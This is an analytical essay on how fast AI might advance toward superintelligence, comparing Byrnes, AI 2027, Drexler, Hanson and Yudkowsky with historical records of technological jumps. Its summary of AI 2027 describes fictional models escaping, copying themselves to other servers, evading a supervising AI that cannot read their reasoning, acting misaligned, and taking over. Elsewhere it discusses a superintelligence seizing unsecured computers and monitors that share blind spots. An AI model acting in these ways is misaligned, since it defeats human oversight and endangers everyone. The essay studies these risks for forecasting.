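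Byrnes thinks much of this is still right. He expects that large language models (LLMs), the frontier models that learn mainly by predicting text, will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. In 2025 he pointed out that no AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He argues that since people can do this, some algorithm can too. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and nobody has discovered.

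Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes takes it to be one general-purpose learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. The instructions for building a brain must be fairly short, because they fit in the human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had nothing to do with life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, so the algorithm has yet to be discovered.

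Byrnes guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. That is a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He thinks a training run would take perhaps a couple of weeks.

He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years over at most about two years. An LLM becomes useful quickly because it imitates what people have written, but in Byrnes's view imitation stops helping at the limit of what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond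 that takes very little more. By the time a brain-like system could do anything that LLMs cannot, its developers would have finished most of the work. This takeoff would be fast even if the AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

Hardly anyone would have advance warning of such a system, because its developers would not need a large data centre or early revenue and so could go from testing to superintelligence without ever releasing a product. Export controls and waiting periods for frontier models would mostly not affect them. Byrnes estimates that, once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence.

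That last estimate makes a single dominant system less certain than Byrnes suggests. He expects the first superintelligence to find a huge number of unexploited opportunities, such as unsecured computers, and to seize them before anyone else can. But if so many groups can build one and the last stage takes so little work, a second might follow within weeks. The first would dominate only if its makers kept the method secret or it acted almost immediately.

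The cortex is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that people will find an efficient version before an inefficient one. Critics reply that researchers who understood only part of how the brain learns could get useful work out of a clumsy imitation by running it on a huge cluster, perhaps combined with an LLM. A company with a lot of chips would do this well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and the clumsy version could automate much of AI research in the meantime.

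Byrnes answers that something would have to hold the clumsy version back through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think what that would be. If researchers got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in 100,000 existing papers on the brain. But inefficiency itself might hold it back, because each saving in computing power takes experiments to find, and until researchers find enough savings, only the largest clusters can run the system well.

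LLM agents might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain research tools, in the same category as a search engine, but this has become harder to believe since 2025. To explain how a simple idea could stay hidden for so long, he pointed to mathematical proofs that look elegant afterwards but took a lot of work to find. AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which is well beyond what a search engine can do. This does not show that LLMs will invent their own replacement, because computers can check a proof far more easily than they can judge a new theory of learning.

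Byrnes adds that he is not sure he cares who makes the discovery, because the dangerous period comes afterwards. But who makes it matters for this scenario, because if a company's own models found the method, the new system would begin in a monitored data centre with many capable AIs already at work, rather than on someone's home computer.

### A company whose models take over its research

*AI 2027* follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onwards. In one of its two endings, the race between companies and countries continues and AI takes over by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four colleagues as their best guess at the time, and they have since revised the dates. The story needs several inventions but no single great discovery, because each model helps to build the next.

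Such a system would need a great deal of hardware. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its first model, Agent-0, with 10²⁷ operations. Its new data centres could then perform 10²⁸ in 150 days, about 500 times the GPT-4 figure. The scenario forecasts that in 2026 such a company would spend 40 billion dollars on computing, earn 35 billion in revenue and draw 6 gigawatts at peak, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

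The table shows how quickly OpenBrain finds better algorithms at each stage, compared with people working without AI.

| Model | Date in the story | Role in research | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Writes code under close management | 1.5 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best engineers | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March to June 2027 | Does all the coding, then most of the research | 4 times, rising to 10 |
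| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Surpasses every human AI researcher | 50 times |

OpenBrain trains Agent-2 continuously, updating its weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection if it escaped. The company keeps it in-house, but Chinese spies steal it in February.

Two inventions then lead to Agent-3. The first lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers instead of written notes. The lists could hold more than a thousand times as much information, but people cannot read them. The second is a training cycle. OpenBrain runs a model on a problem for a long time, or has many copies work on it together, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly and repeats the cycle with the new model. DeepMind trained AlphaGo,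 its Go-playing program, with a similar method.

OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, partly because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. By June, most of the human staff can't usefully contribute. The best researchers still have better judgement than the models about which ideas to try, and without any people the work would go half as fast. But they wake each morning to another week's worth of progress, and when they suggest an idea, they often learn that the models tested it three weeks earlier.

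In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. The staff can barely follow what is happening. They rely on Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4, but Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's internal notation, just as people can't read Agent-3's. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and in only a narrow range of cases could it distinguish honest answers from merely convincing ones.

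In the race ending of AI 2027, AI can do all the intellectual work of AI research by August 2027 and becomes superintelligent four months later, in December. The takeover comes later, but the one-year limit depends on when people can no longer stop the AI, which could be well before the takeover. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario. At a fifth of the speed, those four months would become twenty, so the same sequence of models could end in a takeover too slow to meet the one-year limit.

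At first, only the team, OpenBrain's leaders, a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. The British government's AI safety institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes this to mean only deployment outside the company. Kokotajlo told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he expects most people still to be doing their jobs in much the same way when AI becomes superintelligent, because companies want to automate AI research before professions such as law. However, data centres of this size are hard to hide, so governments would at least know where to look.

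In this account, investors could fund such a system in stages without intending a takeover. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that investors who hesitate to spend a trillion dollars on data centres may still risk 100 billion, and will spend the trillion if that succeeds.

The route described in AI 2027 leads less directly to a single dominant system. OpenBrain's competitors begin three to nine months behind, and in August 2027 China is only two months behind, although its research is slower. The US government considers giving OpenBrain the data centres of the trailing American companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo described a future with one to five leading companies, whose best models would amount to "basically 10 minds". Getting from ten to one would take something like a forced merger or a lead that keeps growing.

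The limited supply of chips is the most obvious obstacle. Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, replies in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes called the usual story of steady algorithmic progress in LLMs somewhat misleading. Both sides agree there is a lot of room for improvement. Even Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to learn the same things. If models like these kept narrowing that gap, a company could build Byrnes's efficient learner this way, but at much greater expense.

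### Many services and no central agent

Drexler observes that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can take over one at a time. One program might suggest designs, while others write code, run tests or monitor finished products. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate all of these. In Drexler's account, "stable systems build stable systems", so advances across the industry would then lead to further advances without any program rewriting itself.

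He uses translation to argue that a system can have great knowledge without broad aims. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job would still begin with one text and end with another. If developers trained it to translate well with little computation, it would spend its computing power on the text and none on plans for the wider world.

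Drexler called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services". It could include agents, but as products with limited jobs. A self-improving agent would need the same abilities in one program, so he expected it to be harder to build and to arrive later. By then the world would have superhuman services for security, and independent systems could check one another's work.

He thought somebody would probably still build a unified agent "unless actively prevented", because the services would make one easier to build and many people dream of building one. He also warned that a group of connected services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

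The main objection, which also weakens the comparison with nanofactories, is that customers want AI that can work alone. Few want to choose among dozens of services and carry the results from one to the next. Someone who wants to be richer would pay for a system they could tell to make money, even if separate services could do all the productive work. Drexler could answer that one more service would coordinate the others and give the customer a single point of contact. But the more that coordinator decides for itself, the more it resembles the agent he wanted to avoid, and he conceded that there is "no bright line" between them.

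The general-purpose agents that companies sell in 2026 mostly support the objection. A customer can ask the same model to write a program, research a market or correct a spreadsheet, and can leave it to finish a job that might take a skilled person a day or more. The companies also use these models in their own research.

Drexler accepted part of this early on. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (Drexler, 2023), he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems, but a single general technology had turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. General agents looked easier to achieve than he had thought, and he expected developers to build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent was more valuable than a set of task-focused ones. He attributed its appeal to inertia, bragging rights and the habit of picturing AI as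 a person.

Some of his description still fits. Most agents work on a task that a person has set, and stop when they finish it. Developers also collect experience from many uses and train the next version centrally, as makers of self-driving cars do, so an agent doesn't have to learn everything itself.

Drexler's safeguards depend on independent systems checking each other, and he expected variety among those systems to arise by itself. The safeguards are weaker when one model provides an enormous number of services, as happens now. If one copy of a model reviews another's work, both may have the same blind spots, and both will have any unintended aim that training gave the model. Developers therefore have to create variety deliberately, either by giving copies further training and different instructions, as Drexler noted, or by using a competitor's model as the reviewer.

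### How the 2008 predictions turned out

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky also produced predictions about how people would make AI, and many of them are now possible to judge.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. Lenat believed that computers learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and thought that if Lenat was right, serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky called Cyc "unreservedly hopeless" and said he would not fear it even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon.

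Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since frontier models do not depend on its database and can do far more than it could. But Lenat's belief that a machine needs to know a great deal has held up better than his method. Frontier models learn from a large part of everything people have written, and they would be of little use without it. A well-known counterexample is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design can do without human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go was a narrow task. The broadest systems since then have relied heavily on human text.

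The two men also disagreed about where progress would come from. Yudkowsky expected it to come from a few deep insights, while Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights. Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, which it had built as part of a plan to use better tools to make better tools. The team had many of the right ideas decades early, but it lost most of its funding within a few years and never became extraordinarily productive. Hanson later added that AI tends to succeed when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

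Events have mostly supported Hanson's view here. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, largely because its makers used graphics chips to train a bigger network than they otherwise could have. Since then, the leading systems have used more and more computing power and many small improvements. But the design of these systems is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Hanson's comparison of a mind to a city, whose intricately connected parts nobody could redesign all at once. Most frontier models use the transformer, a fairly simple design from 2017 that handles language, computer code and images. Their intricacy comes from training, so nobody had to design it piece by piece.

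Yudkowsky's guess about cost has been a poor guide. It would have led people to look for the leading AI in a small office, but the leading systems rely on data centres that cost billions. Small language models do run on home computers, but they are much weaker than the best models, and developers usually train even the small ones on far larger machines. Yudkowsky was talking about what a good enough designer could achieve, so he can still say that nobody has been clever enough. This may be true, but it does not help to predict who will build a dangerous system first.

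Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that computer copies of human brains would come before AI that people design. Yudkowsky did better on that point, since frontier models now exist and copying a human brain still looks very distant.

### Which account fits AI today?

AI development in 2026 looks most like the second account. A few companies train a series of general models on enormous clusters, and each model does more of the work of developing the next. This is still an early stage of the *AI 2027* scenario, because people choose the goals and can still stop the work. Drexler's account fits the way many customers use the models, as services for limited tasks, better than it fits the way companies make them.

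The small-program account would become much more likely if someone showed that a new kind of system could learn a difficult job from scratch on a few chips, then do it better than a frontier model. Byrnes expects almost no warning, so the lack of such a system today is only weak evidence against him. His claim that LLMs will fall short is easier to test. If they stopped improving despite larger clusters and better training, researchers and investors would have more reason to look for alternatives. Byrnes would lose his main reason for expecting a different kind of AI if an LLM built and ran a large company by itself.

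Drexler's services could return for more ordinary reasons. Specialised models are often cheaper to run and more reliable at their own tasks, and a serious accident might lead insurers or regulators to require them. Frontier companies would also have to divide their own research among separately trained systems with limited jobs, because otherwise they could sell only narrow services and still use a general agent internally.

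## How often has a technology jumped ahead suddenly?

If a company's models improve steadily, people will probably see a dangerous system coming, because slightly weaker versions will already be in use. They may have no time to prepare if one model is suddenly far better than the last. Most technologies have improved gradually, although a few records have risen by more than a century's worth of progress at once. AI jumped ahead in mathematics in 2026, but it has not done so across the whole range of work people want it to do.

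### Choosing the past cases

One way to make a forecast is to start from how a group of similar past cases, called a reference class, turned out. Suppose a student plans to finish an essay eight days before the deadline. The student planned to finish the last three essays nine or ten days early but finished them one or two days early. A sensible forecast is about one day early, whatever reasons the student gives for thinking this time will be different. Yudkowsky uses this example in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* and accepts that the method works well for essays, because the new essay is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other.

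Forecasting from similar past events works less well for an intelligence explosion, which has never happened. One writer on LessWrong compared it to prophecies of a new world, and counted none that had come true. Hanson compared it to the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the moment when humans began to design things. Prophecies suggest that nothing will happen, farming and industry suggest a worldwide boom, and the origin of life suggests something much bigger.

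Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and preferred to reason about causes. Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many arguments besides the historical one. He also thought that anyone who reasons from abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" should check how accurate other people's forecasts from them have been. Both had a point, since past cases give a starting estimate, but when they differ from AI as much as these do, a good argument about how AI works should be able to change it a lot.

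### A survey of sudden progress

AI Impacts has tried to count how often technologies jump ahead suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the power of explosives. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for pictures of graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for something they could measure over time, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They had not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions, often because they could not find usable data.

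AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump, or discontinuity, in years of earlier progress. In its example, a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers projected an exponential curve instead of a straight line where the earlier trend was exponential. They ignored discontinuities under ten years and called those over a hundred "large". They also judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the new record to be a surprise.

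Twenty of the 38 trends had a discontinuity of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. Twelve had a large discontinuity that was a clear departure from an established trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events that caused all of these.

| Year | Event | What improved | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 years |
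| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 years |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 years |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 years |
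| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 years |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

Some of these records jumped because steady progress on another measure crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but none could compete with ships across the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. By 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across, an aeroplane could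 make the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile record has a similar explanation. A missile that coasts for most of its flight can cross an ocean only if it travels extremely fast, so the first to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

New science caused other jumps. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found superconductors in an unexpected family of ceramics, and a year later they had one that worked above 90 kelvin. Money and ambition explain a few more jumps. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its holds were never filled and it lost money for years. The German army used the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians,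 and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth building.

Many of the jumps were less important than they look. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends in the survey. Some famous inventions produced no discontinuities in the measures AI Impacts checked. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they were already falling.

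The survey includes two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, was also only a few years ahead, but two earlier years of results are too few to establish much of a trend.

### Explosives before and after 1945

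The largest recent jump in the survey was in the power of explosives, and it is also the one people most often compare to AI. Gunpowder, which dates from around the year 800, is roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1942 the best chemical explosive was about 1.8 times as powerful as TNT. Power had therefore increased by a factor of 3.6 in about 1,140 years, doubling roughly every 620 years.

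Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, weighed about 4,670 kilograms and released as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT. Per kilogram, including the casing, it was therefore about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Going from 1.8 to 4,500 times the power of TNT takes a little over 11 doublings, or about 7,000 years at one doubling every 620 years. This matches the figure in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*.

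The cost of explosive power did not improve in the same way. AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about 10,500 dollars in 1920, in 2014 money. The same energy from an additional bomb like Fat Man cost about 16,800 dollars, or 111,000 dollars including a share of the Manhattan Project. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. But it suggests that the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for its first four years, did not provide more energy per dollar than conventional explosives.

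In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. A nuclear explosive also needs a minimum amount of material to sustain a chain reaction, so its inventors could not start with a weak version and improve it gradually. A commenter objected that engineers can make very weak nuclear bombs, and that the first ones were powerful partly because the military wanted them to be. Even so, most weak designs would still have been more powerful per kilogram than TNT.

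Nothing in AI obviously corresponds to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, as Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are usually thinking of the chain reaction instead. A pile of uranium does very little until it reaches a critical mass, and then it reacts far faster than anyone could have assembled it. AI might likewise do little to improve itself until it reaches some critical level, and then improve very fast. That may be true, but the history of explosives is no evidence for it, because how fast a bomb reacts is separate from how fast bombs improved over the centuries. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, and they improved slowly for a thousand years.

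### What starting estimate does the survey support?

On average, a trend in the survey had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, clear discontinuity in any one year, but about 14 per cent of all the progress in these trends came in such jumps. The annual chance is the better guide to whether AI will jump next year, while the share of progress is the better guide to whether it will jump at the point that matters most, when it goes from being controllable to being dangerous. Based on that share, a starting estimate of the chance that AI makes this step in a jump of a hundred years or more is about one in seven.

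That figure is probably too high, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. They regard their figures as roughly an upper limit for technology in general. But they could have missed a few jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history. Much of their data from before the eighteenth century is also unreliable.

A more serious problem is that the size of a hundred-year jump depends on how fast the technology was already improving. When explosives doubled in power every 620 years, a hundred-year jump would have made them only about 12 per cent more powerful. If a technology doubles in performance every year, the same jump multiplies its performance by about 10³⁰. AI is improving quickly, so a jump of two or three years might be enough to leave people unprepared. The survey gives good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly advance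 by a century, but it leaves out jumps as small as three years and so gives little reason to doubt those.

A rapid takeover could also happen without a jump, if a trend became much steeper. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, then by 5.7. Grace warns that this pattern was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a sudden advance would be a sign that more will follow.

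### Farming, industry and a possible next era

Hanson's reference class is the economy as a whole. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the last two million years into three eras of roughly steady growth. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers, and so their total output, doubled about every 224,000 years. Output doubled about every 900 years after farming spread, and about every 15 years with industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and about a further 60-fold with industry.

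Hanson argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that after another change of this size, the world economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives somewhat slower doubling times of three months and three weeks. His faster figures fit the model he preferred in a 1998 paper, which treats the move to industry as unfinished and gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years. Another model in that paper fits the history almost as well, and its estimates for the next doubling time range from about two and a half weeks to four years.

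If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, relative to the speed of growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the change first becoming noticeable. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold. A change as sharp as the shift to farming would happen even faster.

Hanson expected the whole economy to take part. An improvement in one industry soon runs into diminishing returns, because farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small share of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing cheaper. But wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace most workers would affect almost everything. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson writes that factories can already double their equipment in weeks or months, while the supply of workers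 grows slowly. If factories could also make machines that replace workers, output might double every month or so.

His reference class therefore supports very fast growth but gives little reason to expect a single system to leave everyone else behind. In the 2008 article, he thought it unlikely that one machine would race ahead unnoticed and take over the world any time soon.

Two changes of era are very few to generalise from, and historians can only guess at the size of the economy thousands of years ago. Paul Christiano also sees a different pattern in similar data. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and growth has been slower since. This looks more like a long acceleration that stalled in the 1970s than a sudden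 switch between eras. Neither reading is secure. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had modelled the figures in detail admitted that the data may be too poor for elaborate mathematics to settle the matter.

### From apes to humans

Like Byrnes, Yudkowsky pointed out that our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago, but he took this as evidence of a jump in intelligence itself. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to catch termites. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that improvements to our ancestors' brains did not become steadily harder for evolution to produce. If a modest change to a brain can make that much difference, a modest change to an AI system might do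 the same.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to make technology. A chimpanzee with a slight talent for engineering would not have had more offspring, so evolution left an easy improvement unmade for millions of years. When our ancestors began to learn a lot from one another, this ability became useful and evolution improved it quickly. On his view, if evolution had selected for engineering all along, many mediocre engineers would have appeared before a good one. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can. They should find the easy improvements as they go, so fewer should be left to arrive all at once.

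Christiano also argued that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first, because it is easier to make. By this argument, somebody will first build an AI that is almost as good as the one in the takeover scenario, and that AI will already have transformed the economy and military power. The better system will then face a world with nearly the same abilities.

This doesn't work if the slightly worse version is useless or appears only just beforehand. An hour before the first nuclear pile became critical in 1942, it was almost critical but had had no major effect on the world. An aeroplane that can fly 1,500 miles is nearly as good as one that can fly 1,600 for most purposes, but not for crossing the Atlantic. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether AI has such a threshold. So far the evidence favours Christiano, since companies have released a long series of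 models and found customers for even the weaker ones. But developers can try to improve only the kinds of AI they know about. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm is still undiscovered, they may have missed it, much as evolution did not select for skill at engineering.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposed a test that could settle the matter. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. He expected a slow takeoff, but even that would be an unprecedented boom, with growth of about 19 per cent a year. Neither kind of doubling has begun. Output has recently grown by less than 3.5 per cent a year, taking more than 20 years to double.

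However, economic output responds late to advances in AI. A company could use its best system for its own research for months before the work affected national statistics, and a takeover could happen in that time. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could meet the one-year limit, if people lost the ability to stop AI during the takeoff's last and fastest year.

### Has AI already jumped?

Mathematics jumped ahead suddenly in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most had been solved in the previous six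 months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' method gives a rough size for this jump. There were fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, so 32 would have taken at least 34 years at that rate. They took half a year, so the discontinuity is at least 33 years. This is well short of 100 years, but no AI trend in the original survey had a jump close to this size. The solutions came over several months and from more than one company, so progress seems to have sped up sharply without a single breakthrough behind all of them.

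Models' mathematical ability had been rising for some time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems with known answers, the best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025 and 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. A model that can complete most of a proof but not all of it solves no open problems, so fairly steady improvement can suddenly bring many of them within reach, just as steadily improving aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic. Computers can also check proofs, so thousands of agents can try different approaches without waiting for a person to judge them.

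Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test outside mathematics, rose similarly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent under the same standard conditions, and 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

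That rise can't be expressed as years of progress at the earlier rate, because AI Impacts needs at least two earlier results to establish a trend. It is also less surprising than it looks, because when people design a test around what current models can't do, scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose in a similar way, from 3 per cent for the best-known model of May 2025 to 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra a year and a half later. But this rise took eight months, which is well within the one-year limit. Anyone who had planned in March on the assumption that AI was hopeless at this kind of reasoning would have been badly wrong by November.

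A jump in general ability would have to show up in many kinds of work at about the same time. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and compares their work with a professional's, is a better guide to this than a test of reasoning. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025, and Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3 per cent in November 2026. That is very fast progress, but the best agents still failed at most of the jobs in the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Google DeepMind also reported in October that its index of general capability had been rising at a steady rate.

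A jump in a single field could still be dangerous, depending on the field. Sudden superhuman skill at proving theorems would not give a system control over anything, but a system that became superhuman at AI research, for example, could use that skill to improve its successors at everything else.

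## When does AI that improves AI speed up, and when does it stall?

If AI became superhuman at AI research, each improvement would speed up the work by giving the developer more or better AI researchers, but it would also use up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement would take more work. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is. Economists have a simple way of comparing the two, and their estimates put AI close to the point where they balance, with a wide margin of error on both sides.

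### The simplest model

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Call the quality of its software A. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number working twice as productively, so the amount of research the company does each month is proportional to A.

The other half of the model describes how much the research improves the software. E is the total research effort so far, and the returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles each time E doubles, so A is proportional to E^r. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, the company has to quadruple its total effort to make the software twice as good.

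E grows each month by an amount proportional to A, so its growth rate is proportional to A/E. The growth rate of A is r times that. Since E is proportional to A^(1/r), this gives (with ∝ meaning "is proportional to"):

growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is steady. If r is less than 1, growth slows down. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

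The table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for the time software improvements currently take to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level.

| r | Each doubling takes | Next three doublings | Length of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 months | About 15 months (3.4 times the first doubling) |
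| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 months | About 41 months (9.2 times the first doubling) |
| 1 | The same time | 4.5 months each | No end |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 9, 18 and 36 months | No end |

In the first two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so mathematically the software becomes infinitely good. In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each doubling took half as long as the last, which is the extreme case where r is infinite.

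No real series of doublings can finish like this. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond the limits of computation and physics, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. Training time is also a limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and with r = 2 the third doubling would already have to be shorter than that. Developers can partly get round this by improving a model after its main training or by finding methods that need less training, but how far is unclear. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a limited time unless the time for each trip round the loop rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

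A takeover would require only enough progress within a year, not infinite progress. If software's first doubling takes 4.5 months, it would become at least 16 times as good in a year with an r of 2, about eight times with an r of 1.2, and about six times with steady growth. Over a single year, then, the value of r makes less difference than you might expect from talk of explosions.

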